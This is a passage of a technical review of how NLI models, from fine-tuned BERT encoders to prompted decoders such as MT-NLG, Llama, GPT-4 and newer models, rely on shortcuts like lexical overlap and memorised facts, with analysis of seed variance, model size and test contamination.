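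The 100 copies also share one set of pretrained weights, so they understate how much chance matters. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds and fine-tuned each model five times. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, and two from different runs agreed on 82%. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. The problem persists in BERT-large, which is three times the size of BERT-base. The underspecification paper fine-tuned five separately pretrained copies of BERT-large 20 times each, and both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected the stress test results.

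### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether copies that follow different rules end up in different parts of the landscape. They took pairs of the 100 copies and mixed their weights in varying proportions. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the weights of two copies and *L* is the loss, the barrier between them is

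$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

A barrier near zero means that every mixture of the two copies works about as well as the copies themselves, while a high barrier means that the mixtures do worse. For each pair, the researchers measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between the two copies, using ordinary MultiNLI data, and clustered the copies by this score.

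The copies formed a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the smaller one 9.6%, and none of the 12 got more than about 16% right. On MultiNLI, the clusters scored almost the same (84.4% and 83.9%). Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and the larger one as aware of grammar. But the larger cluster has its own shortcut, and its members tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, where a model has to reject a complete clause of the premise. The larger cluster generalizes only by comparison with the other 12 copies, since 30% is below the 50% expected from guessing.

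Juneja and colleagues also tracked 100 copies of BERT-base during fine-tuning on paraphrases. Copies near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes drifted into the stronger one, but those near its centre became more firmly settled there. They conclude that longer training would not help a copy in the wrong region. But their models trained for only three epochs, and Tu and colleagues and Bandel and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS kept rising well after that, so the conclusion seems too strong, at least for natural language inference.

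Not all encoders form the two clusters. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa had barriers of similar height but no clear clusters, and did better on the overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining explains the difference. Model size can't explain it, because the two models have the same architecture. The clusters also mostly disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model, but accuracy on the overlap pairs changed only slightly.

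Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layer at which the copies begin to differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the lexical overlap pairs and built hybrids, running a sentence through the early layers of one copy and the remaining layers of another. Hybrids of two good copies or two bad ones lost almost no accuracy on MultiNLI. Hybrids of a good and a bad copy also worked if the switch came early, but their accuracy dropped significantly if more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy. The researchers also compared the copies' internal representations statistically and found that the differences were concentrated in the later layers.

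Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies build generally useful features and that each copy's strategy emerges only in the final layers. This fits the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that retraining only the last layer improves worst-group accuracy on negation. But the comparison used the extremes of the 100 copies, so it is weaker evidence about the many in between.

### Why scores on HANS vary so much

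Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, asked why stress test scores vary more between seeds than ordinary scores do. They split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. Over many seeds, the variance of the accuracy on *N* examples is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

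The first sum is the noise in individual predictions, which mostly averages out over thousands of examples. The second measures how far predictions change together, which doesn't average out. On MultiNLI's development set, BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and noise in individual predictions alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, and that noise alone would have produced 0.10.

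HANS scores vary this much between runs because the pairs come from only 30 templates, so a run that learns to handle one template gets hundreds of pairs right at once. By these figures, HANS has 30,000 pairs but is as noisy between runs as a set of about 130 unrelated examples. Even 1.51 points understates the problem, because it is for HANS as a whole, and the non-entailed overlap pairs, where the variation is concentrated, make up only a sixth of the set.

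Choosing the best checkpoint of each run did little to reduce the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint of each BERT-base run and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51.

### Whether larger models vary less

Zhou and colleagues trained the base and large versions of three encoders on SNLI and MultiNLI together, with ten seeds each. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets, on HANS and on the negation stress test ("and false is not true"). The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how often the base model would beat the large one by luck if researchers compared one run of each, or the averages of five runs.

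| Test | Encoder | Base | Large | Base wins, one run each | Base wins, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 62.3% (1.51) | 72.4% (1.78) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 72.5% (1.02) | 75.9% (0.99) | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| HANS | XLNet | 66.3% (1.08) | 75.8% (1.22) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Negation | BERT | 55.4% (0.65) | 62.3% (1.55) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
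| Negation | RoBERTa | 57.4% (0.63) | 60.0% (2.04) | 11% | 0.3% |
| Negation | XLNet | 57.2% (0.56) | 60.5% (3.25) | 16% | 1.3% |

The spread across seeds does not shrink as models get larger. On HANS it stays about the same in all three families, though with ten seeds each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter. Tu and colleagues' five seeds had suggested that BERT-large is much more stable than BERT-base, but these results don't support that. On the negation test, the large models vary two to six times as much as the base models, too big a difference to be chance.

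The last row shows how the calculation works. Let *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> be the standard deviations of the base and large models. If researchers average *n* runs of each, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_B^2 + s_L^2}{n}}$$

For XLNet on the negation test, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 points with one run each. If the ten-seed averages are exact, the true gap is also 3.3 points. The base model therefore scores higher whenever the observed gap falls more than one standard error below the true one, which happens 16% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. The observed gap would be more than twice its true size equally often. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

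Results on a single part of HANS are much less reliable. BERT-base has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs on the non-entailed overlap pairs, so the average of five runs still has a standard error of 5.4 points. If a larger model varied as much and were truly 10 points better, it would still score lower than BERT-base in 28% of comparisons between single runs and 9% of comparisons between five-run averages.

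Variation between fine-tuning runs therefore can't explain the large gains from size on HANS, but it could explain gains of two or three points. Worst-group accuracy on negation also varies between runs. With the standard deviations in *UNMASK*, RoBERTa's nine-point lead over BERT would disappear in about 8% of single-run comparisons.

In the ten-seed results on the negation test, BERT-large lost about 25 points when the phrase was added and BERT-base lost 30. This is a bigger advantage for the large model than earlier figures from separate papers had suggested, and one reason may be that Zhou and colleagues added SNLI to the training data. But the large versions of RoBERTa and XLNet lost as many points as their base versions.

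The largest encoders in these experiments have roughly 350 million parameters, so the results don't show whether fine-tuned decoders with billions of parameters vary as much.

### Examples that larger models get wrong

Averages can also hide examples on which a larger model does worse. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, looked for such examples in MultiNLI. Comparing one run of each size is misleading because predictions also vary with the fine-tuning seed. Their BERT-large was wrong on 4.5% of the examples that BERT-base got right, but two BERT-base runs with different seeds disagreed on about 8% of examples.

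The researchers therefore pretrained five sizes of BERT, from BERT-mini to BERT-large, with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times. This gave them 50 models of each size, so they could estimate how often a given size gets each example right. To see how many apparent declines would arise by chance, they also compared two mixed groups, each containing half the small models and half the large ones. Let *D*(*t*) be the share of examples on which the large models' accuracy is lower by at least *t*, and *D*′(*t*) the same share for the mixed groups. The true share of examples that get worse with size is, on average, at least

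$$D(t) - D'(t)$$

From BERT-mini to BERT-large, accuracy fell by at least 40 points on 4.22% of examples, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. Accuracy therefore gets worse with size on at least about 4% of examples, while overall accuracy rises by ten points. From BERT-base to BERT-large, it gets worse on at least 1.2%.

Some of these examples have bad labels. Zhong and colleagues checked a sample of those that BERT-mini almost always got right and BERT-large almost always got wrong, along with examples from the rest of the data, without knowing which group each came from. They judged 66% of the labels in the first group correct and 9% wrong, against 86% and 5% for the rest. So BERT-large does worse on some correctly labeled examples, but the researchers found no pattern in them. A small model can be right for a bad reason. If BERT-mini labels a contradiction correctly because it contains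 "never", BERT-large's error on that example could be a sign that it relies on the word less. Sorting the examples by cue would help test this.

The same models show how chance affects individual predictions at each size. Zhong and colleagues divided the average error on MultiNLI into a part that remains whatever the seed, a part due to the pretraining seed and a part due to the fine-tuning seed:

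| Model | Remains whatever the seed | Due to pretraining seed | Due to fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| BERT-small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| BERT-medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| BERT-base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 |

As models get larger, the pretraining seed has less effect and the fine-tuning seed has slightly more. Because total error also falls, the fine-tuning seed's share of it rises from 14% for BERT-mini to 27% for BERT-large. This pattern isn't visible in overall MultiNLI accuracy, because its standard deviation is only 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size.

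## Prompted decoders of up to 530 billion parameters on inference tests

During fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the encoders tested on HANS learned to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share their words. If a prompted decoder does the same, the behavior must come from its pretraining text, from instruction tuning or from the examples in the prompt.

Prompting also removes the variation between fine-tuning seeds, but results then depend on which examples the researcher puts in the prompt. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five instruction-tuned decoders with 3 to 9 billion parameters on MultiNLI, drawing the examples at random ten times. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between draws of 0.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 4.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI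 varies by only 0.2 or 0.3 points between fine-tuning seeds.

### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

Microsoft and NVIDIA trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) on 270 billion tokens. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) turned each HANS pair into a true-or-false question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. The examples in the prompt came from different HANS templates than the pair being tested. The team also tested the model on the second round of Adversarial NLI, where random guessing gets 33% right.

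| Test | Model | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| HANS | MT-NLG (530 billion) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | GPT-3 (175 billion) | 35.4% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | MT-NLG (530 billion) | 36.6% | 39.7% | 39.6% |

Without examples in the prompt, MT-NLG was close to chance on HANS, partly because it gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 70% on average. It also strongly preferred one of the two answers regardless of the sentence pair. With two examples, the combined probability rose to 100% and the preference weakened.

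Smith and colleagues also tested snapshots of MT-NLG from earlier in pretraining. Most of the snapshots did best with two examples, and only the largest and longest-trained models gained from more. GPT-2 stayed at chance regardless of the number of examples. GPT-2 and MT-NLG differ in their training text as well as their size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Performance did improve with more pretraining across the snapshots, which differ only in the amount of pretraining.

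The mix of labels in the prompt mattered too. Accuracy with two examples was 70.2%, and it rose to 73% when both were entailments. The figure of 73.2% in the table is probably this result, which makes it the best of several prompts and not a typical one. Let *P*(True) and *P*(False) be the probabilities of the two answers. The model rejects an entailment when

$$\frac{P(\text{False})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})} > \tau$$

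with *τ* normally at one half. Moving *τ* as well raised accuracy to 78.6%. This correction resembles the recalibration that helped BERT-base after extra training on forgettable examples. A threshold that suits HANS may not suit other data.

Examples labelled "entailment" make a model more likely to answer "entailment". If that raised accuracy, MT-NLG had probably been rejecting too many pairs, which is the opposite of the error the overlap rule would cause. Yet Smith and colleagues also found that the model relies on overlap by default. These scores make it hard to separate the model's general bias toward one answer from its response to overlap.

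The best of these results roughly matches that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which scores between 77% and 82% on HANS with 1/1,500 of the parameters. On Adversarial NLI, MT-NLG scored 39.6% with the passage, while a RoBERTa trained on the task scored 46.3% without it. However, MT-NLG was given only a handful of examples, while RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands.

Prompting didn't remove the problem of narrow training data either. As Smith and colleagues added examples to the prompt, accuracy rose substantially if they allowed examples from the same template as the test pair, but tended to fall if all the examples came from other templates. They conclude that learning from a prompt follows much the same principles as learning by changing weights.

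### GPT-3 against fine-tuned encoders

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, argue that a prompted GPT-3 generalizes more robustly than smaller fine-tuned models. They used code-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 line, prompted with 16 random examples from the ordinary training data. Their comparison scores for fine-tuned encoders match those of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the experiments by Tu and colleagues.

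| | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Drop | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |
| Drop | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

GPT-3's small drop in accuracy from MultiNLI to HANS is weak evidence of robustness. Its drop is 9.7 points smaller than RoBERTa-large's only because it scores 11.5 points lower on MultiNLI, and it also scores 1.8 points lower on HANS. Si and colleagues write that GPT-3 is more accurate on the shifted tests, but on HANS this is true against BERT-large and not against RoBERTa-large. Subtracting one accuracy from the other is also questionable because MultiNLI has three labels and HANS has two. A model that guessed at random would score about 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on HANS, a rise of 17 points.

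GPT-3's 73.7% on PAWS is barely above the 72% from always answering "not a paraphrase", so it could mean only that GPT-3 lacks the encoders' tendency to answer "paraphrase" when the words match. Si and colleagues' best evidence comes from a contrast set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. RoBERTa-base and GPT-3 did about equally well on the original questions (86.1% and 85.5%), but after small edits that changed the answers, RoBERTa-base fell to 71.1% and GPT-3 to 80.0%.

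These comparisons change the model's size, its architecture and the way it learns the task at once. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) raises this objection to several such studies, which compare a prompted model of 175 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one of about 350 million. If the prompted model generalizes better, the reason could be prompting or size.

### Six shortcuts and several sizes of decoder

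Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, come closer to a test of size, because they include three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Their Shortcut Suite starts from 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with balanced labels and adds test sets for six shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent sets, each with 3,000 pairs from HANS, half of them entailed.
- A negation set, which adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the MultiNLI hypotheses.
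- A position set, which repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence.
- A style set, in which a program rewrites the premises in the English of the Bible.

Yuan and colleagues prompted models for a direct answer, with or without three random MultiNLI examples, and for step-by-step reasoning, also with or without examples. They ran Llama 3 only without examples. The table averages their HANS results over the three sets. Each cell lists accuracy on entailed pairs, accuracy on non-entailed pairs, and their mean.

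| Model | MultiNLI, direct answer | HANS, direct answer | HANS, three examples | HANS, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42% | 70 / 37, mean 54 | 59 / 56, mean 57 | 66 / 41, mean 53 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 54% | 98 / 16, mean 57 | 92 / 24, mean 58 | 55 / 58, mean 57 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 58% | 69 / 43, mean 56 | 100 / 3, mean 51 | 72 / 47, mean 59 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62% | 84 / 59, mean 72 | – | 59 / 80, mean 69 |
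| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 93 / 49, mean 71 | – | 74 / 76, mean 75 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 49% | 54 / 82, mean 68 | 77 / 63, mean 70 | 77 / 72, mean 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 65 / 61, mean 63 | 94 / 24, mean 59 | 73 / 57, mean 65 |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 83 / 65, mean 74 | 95 / 53, mean 74 | 70 / 70, mean 70 |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 96 / 85, mean 90 | 94 / 88, mean 91 | 96 / 85, mean 91 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly, with or without examples. The table clearly supports this for Llama 2 with three examples, where accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls from 56% to 24% to 3% as the model grows. The largest model answers "entailment" on about 98% of the pairs with complete overlap, but it doesn't give that answer to everything, since it still gets 58% of the MultiNLI pairs right in this setting.

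When the prompt includes no examples, the claim doesn't hold for Llama 2, where the 70-billion-parameter model is the best of the three on non-entailed pairs. The larger Llama 3 model does better than the smaller one on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs (97% against 89%) but much worse on constituent pairs (11% against 40%), and the two have nearly the same mean. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on non-entailed pairs of every type under every prompt. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, but if GPT-4 is the larger one, this result also goes against the claim.

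The scores also mix reliance on overlap with a general preference for one label. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, whose labels are balanced, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "entailment" too often and Mistral answered "neutral" too often. On HANS, a model that prefers "entailment" appears to follow the overlap rule, while one that prefers "neutral" appears to resist it, since "neutral" counts as non-entailment. This may be why Mistral seems robust in the direct setting, where it scored 82% on non-entailed pairs but only 54% on entailed ones. ChatGLM3, a 6-billion-parameter decoder that isn't in the table, labelled every HANS pair an entailment when given three examples. It scored 36% on MultiNLI in the same setting, barely above chance, so its HANS result probably has little to do with overlap.

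### The added phrases

On the negation set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when it answered directly, the largest drop of any model in that setting. Llama 3's accuracy fell by 10.6 points at 8 billion parameters and by 14.8 at 70 billion. But the larger Llama 3 started with higher accuracy, and both sizes lost about the same share of their margin above the 33% expected from guessing, a little over a third.

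Most of the errors BERT-large and XLNet made on the older version of this test were pairs mislabelled as neutral. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead answered "contradiction" more often, which suggests a reaction to the negation word. GPT-4 also lost more points to one phrase with a negation (31) than to five repetitions of a phrase without one (18).

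Some of the loss may come from the phrases, because not all of them are obviously true. One of the six is "and history never change", and a careful reader might well decide the premise doesn't support it, which would make "neutral" a reasonable answer for many of those pairs.

### Reasoning step by step

Yuan and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 16% to 58% but lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 98% to 55%, so the mean stayed at 57%. The model changed how often it predicted "entailment" without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, as BERT-base did during longer fine-tuning. Across the models in the table, reasoning changed mean HANS accuracy by between minus four and plus seven points, with almost no change for GPT-4.

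The gains are larger on the negation set. Gemini Pro went from 53.1% to 65.2% and GPT-3.5 from 39.8% to 51.5%. GPT-4 rose only to 58.3%, but it reached 67.3% when the prompt also contained solved examples with their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can also follow the shortcut. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restates the same idea, and answered "entailment". Yuan and colleagues checked models' reasoning for steps that contradict each other, and for most models, fewer than half of the answers passed. But the checker was another NLI model, so it may have reacted to the same surface features.

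### Which examples go in the prompt

Three examples from MultiNLI lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 61% to 24%. Yuan and colleagues then replaced them with examples from each shortcut set. They write that the model still did worse than with no examples, but in their figures this is true only for non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. Its mean accuracy on HANS was 72%, compared with 63% without examples, and it also improved on the negation, position and style sets. The HANS examples may have shared a template with the test pair, which Smith and colleagues had found to help a great deal.

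A single example can shift a model's answers considerably. Dikaios and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance between the labels that a model predicts and the correct ones. If *p̂*(*c*) is the share of predictions with label *c* and *p*(*c*) its true share, then

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \big|\hat p(c) - p(c)\big|$$

On MultiNLI, the distance can't exceed two thirds, which is its value for a model that always gives the same label. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a distance of 0.141 without examples, 0.007 after one entailment example and 0.296 after one neutral example. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 0.607 after a neutral example, so it gave the same label to about 94% of the pairs. Mistral's accuracy didn't depend significantly on the label of the example.

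Entailment examples gave the best results for most combinations of model and dataset. Dikaios and colleagues didn't test any shortcuts, but their results suggest a problem for studies that do. If randomly chosen examples happen to include more entailments for one model than for another, the models' HANS scores will differ even if both react to overlap in the same way. *DecodingTrust* (2023) also reports that cues planted in the examples misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4.

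Their MultiNLI scores also show that size doesn't reliably predict performance among small decoders. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at 81% and beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 12 points. But it needed many examples to do so, and with only one it gave nearly every pair the same label.

### Several biases in one example

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* that newer models resist single shortcuts better but do badly when several point to the same wrong label. To find features that still affect a recent model, they selected MultiNLI pairs with a given feature and balanced labels, and counted how often GPT-5.1 gave each label. When the two sentences were very similar in meaning, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the pairs, although that was the correct label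 for a third of them.

They chose five features that push the model towards "entailment". The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise, shares over 80% of its words, is close to it in meaning, contains a speculative word such as "might", and refers to a man in a job that mostly men do. They then filled templates with names, jobs and verb phrases to make 6,000 pairs with all five features (MB-Ben-5) and another 6,000 with a random three of them (MB-Ben-3). These are the accuracies for direct answers without examples and with three from MultiNLI:

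| Model | Prompt | MultiNLI | HANS | MB-Ben-3 | MB-Ben-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | no examples | 72.8% | 65.5% | 49.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | three examples | 75.9% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | no examples | 82.6% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | three examples | 84.4% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | no examples | 86.3% | 76.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
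| Qwen3, 235 billion | three examples | 88.6% | 79.8% | 71.3% | 56.9% |

Across the three models, HANS accuracy rises by about eight points from 8 to 27 billion parameters and by about three from 27 to 235 billion. The models come from different companies, so size isn't the only difference between them. Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust on the new benchmark, but Gemma 3 beats the much larger Qwen3 in three of the four comparisons. In a cleaner test of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the average probability they gave to "entailment" on MB-Ben-5 fell slightly with size.

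Sun and colleagues also compared answers with and without extended reasoning before the answer, in an updated version of the paper that covers more recent models:

| Model | MB-Ben-3, direct | MB-Ben-3, reasoning | MB-Ben-5, direct | MB-Ben-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
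| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

They call the gains from reasoning small, which is fair for MB-Ben-5 but not for GPT-5.1 on MB-Ben-3, where it gained 17 points.

The low scores on MB-Ben-5 may have another explanation. In a third of its pairs, the premise gives a person a unisex name, such as Alex the constable, and the hypothesis says "he". These pairs are neutral only because Alex could be a woman, but a reader who sees the two sentences together will probably take "he" to mean Alex, and the hypothesis then follows. A model that reads all these pairs this way and makes no other mistakes would score 66.7%, and all the models score below that. This reading may reflect a gender stereotype or just the normal way to read a pronoun, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. It can't be the whole explanation, because models also made many errors on contradictions.

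The decline from HANS to MB-Ben doesn't by itself show that biases add up, because HANS has two labels and MB-Ben has three, and their sentences are different. Features that push in opposite directions did seem to offset each other slightly. On SNLI pairs that were similar in meaning but shared few words, Gemma 3 scored 74.3%, compared with 73.6% on pairs that had only the similarity in meaning.

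### Whether the models have already seen the tests

Large decoders are trained on huge amounts of web text, and SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS have been public for years, so test material may be in the training data. This contamination could push the results either way. A model that had memorised HANS with its labels would appear not to rely on the overlap rule, while one trained on MultiNLI's labelled pairs might have learned their cues, much as a fine-tuned encoder does. Larger models can memorise more of their training data, so the effects of contamination could also be mistaken for an effect of size.

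Smith and colleagues tried to keep test data out of training by searching the training documents for word sequences that also occur in their test tasks, then cutting out each match with 200 characters on either side. Of about 320 million documents, they split 35,988 and removed 1,109. This filter catches copied text but not reworded versions, and their description of it doesn't name HANS. For commercial models such as GPT-4, outsiders can't check the training data at all. Even with Llama 3.1, an openly available model, Dikaios and colleagues couldn't tell whether uneven results came from training on particular tasks or from leaked data. The model ranked first of their five on a set of school science questions but fourth on MultiNLI.

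The scores themselves limit how much some models can have memorised. Suppose that a model recalls the labels of a share *m* of the test pairs and gets a share *a* of the rest right. Its accuracy is then

$$A = m + (1-m)\,a \;\ge\; m$$

With three examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right on 3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, so it can't have recalled more than 3% of their labels, unless the examples somehow blocked its memory. The same reasoning can't rule out recall for GPT-4, which got 100% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right without examples. But GPT-4 got only 74% of the subsequence pairs right. Both kinds of pair are in the same public file, so a model reciting the labels should do about equally well on both.

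New test pairs are a more direct check for memorisation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found the same pattern on new pairs as on MultiNLI. The MB-Ben pairs were also new when Sun and colleagues made them, but they have since put the dataset on a public website, so future models may train on it too.

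## Memorised facts and patterns in the prompt as cues for larger decoders

A decoder can answer a test question using facts memorised in pretraining, even if the test was not in its training data. For example, the fact that Google owns YouTube appears many times in pretraining text, so if the hypothesis is "Google owns YouTube", the model can answer "entailment" without using the premise. Larger models memorise more facts and pick up patterns in a prompt more easily, which are both reasons to expect them to use some cues more than smaller models do.

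### The random-premise test

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested how remembered facts affect the decoders LLaMA (65 billion parameters), PaLM (540 billion) and GPT-3.5. Most of their test pairs come from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the two sentences of a pair link the same two things with different verb phrases. They used the 1,784 pairs from its test set in which the inference is valid in only one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the other way round. Half of these pairs are entailments.

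The researchers first showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If a model answered "true", they called the hypothesis "attested" for that model. Then they replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one that takes the same kinds of subject and object. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", and the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A random premise almost never entails the hypothesis, so they counted every "entailment" answer as an error.

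GPT-3.5 wrongly predicted entailment for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses, which it already judged true, and for 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio stayed at 2.2. LLaMA and PaLM had no training after pretraining, so McKenna and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pretraining.

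The reported gap may be slightly too large. The researchers checked the altered pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments. If these were more common among the attested hypotheses, some of the extra "errors" on those hypotheses were correct answers. In the extreme case, where half of the hypotheses are attested and all the accidental entailments are in that half, they could explain 19 points of GPT-3.5's 22.5-point gap. Such an uneven split is unlikely, but the paper doesn't report the actual one.

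### A hypothesis-only cue that needs no labels

The models in this test behave like hypothesis-only classifiers, but they use a different cue. A trained classifier learns from labelled pairs that "sleeping" goes with contradiction, whereas a prompted decoder's prior judgement of whether the hypothesis is true influences its answer to a question about the premise. McKenna and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained by Poliak and colleagues may also have used some memorised facts.

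Remembered facts are a poor cue on these datasets. Based on the paper's counts, a rule that answers "entailment" whenever a model calls the hypothesis true and "no entailment" otherwise would be right on 53% to 56% of the Levy/Holt pairs, depending on the model, and on 56% to 60% of the test pairs in the first RTE dataset. Guessing gets 50% on both. The decoders use attestation even though it hardly helps on this data, whereas a fine-tuned encoder uses "never" because the word helps it in training. Presumably the decoders learned the habit from ordinary text, in which most of the conclusions people write down are true.

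To measure the cost, the researchers divided the original pairs, without random premises, by whether the label agrees with this rule. They turned each answer into a score for entailment. If the model gives its chosen answer the probability *s*, then

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,s & \text{if the answer is ``entailment''} \\ 0.5 - 0.5\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Varying the threshold on *S* gives a curve of precision (the share of "entailment" answers that are right) against recall (the share of real entailments that the model finds). The table shows the area under this curve, rescaled so that a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

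| Dataset | Model | Label agrees with the model's memory | Label goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt | LLaMA, 65 billion | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| Levy/Holt | GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| Levy/Holt | PaLM, 540 billion | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| RTE | LLaMA, 65 billion | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| RTE | GPT-3.5 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| RTE | PaLM, 540 billion | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 perform close to random when the label contradicts what they have memorised. PaLM's performance drops least on both datasets, and barely drops on RTE. These results don't support the view that larger models depend more on memory, but they aren't good evidence against it either, because the three models come from different companies and McKenna and colleagues tested only the largest model in each family. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in a smaller check.

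### Names as keys to memory

If a model recognises a fact by the names in it, changing the names should hide the fact. McKenna and colleagues tested this on pairs such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". They replaced the names with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), names that are rare in news text, or names that are common in it ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"). None of these changes affects the right answer. The table shows recall on Levy/Holt.

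| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
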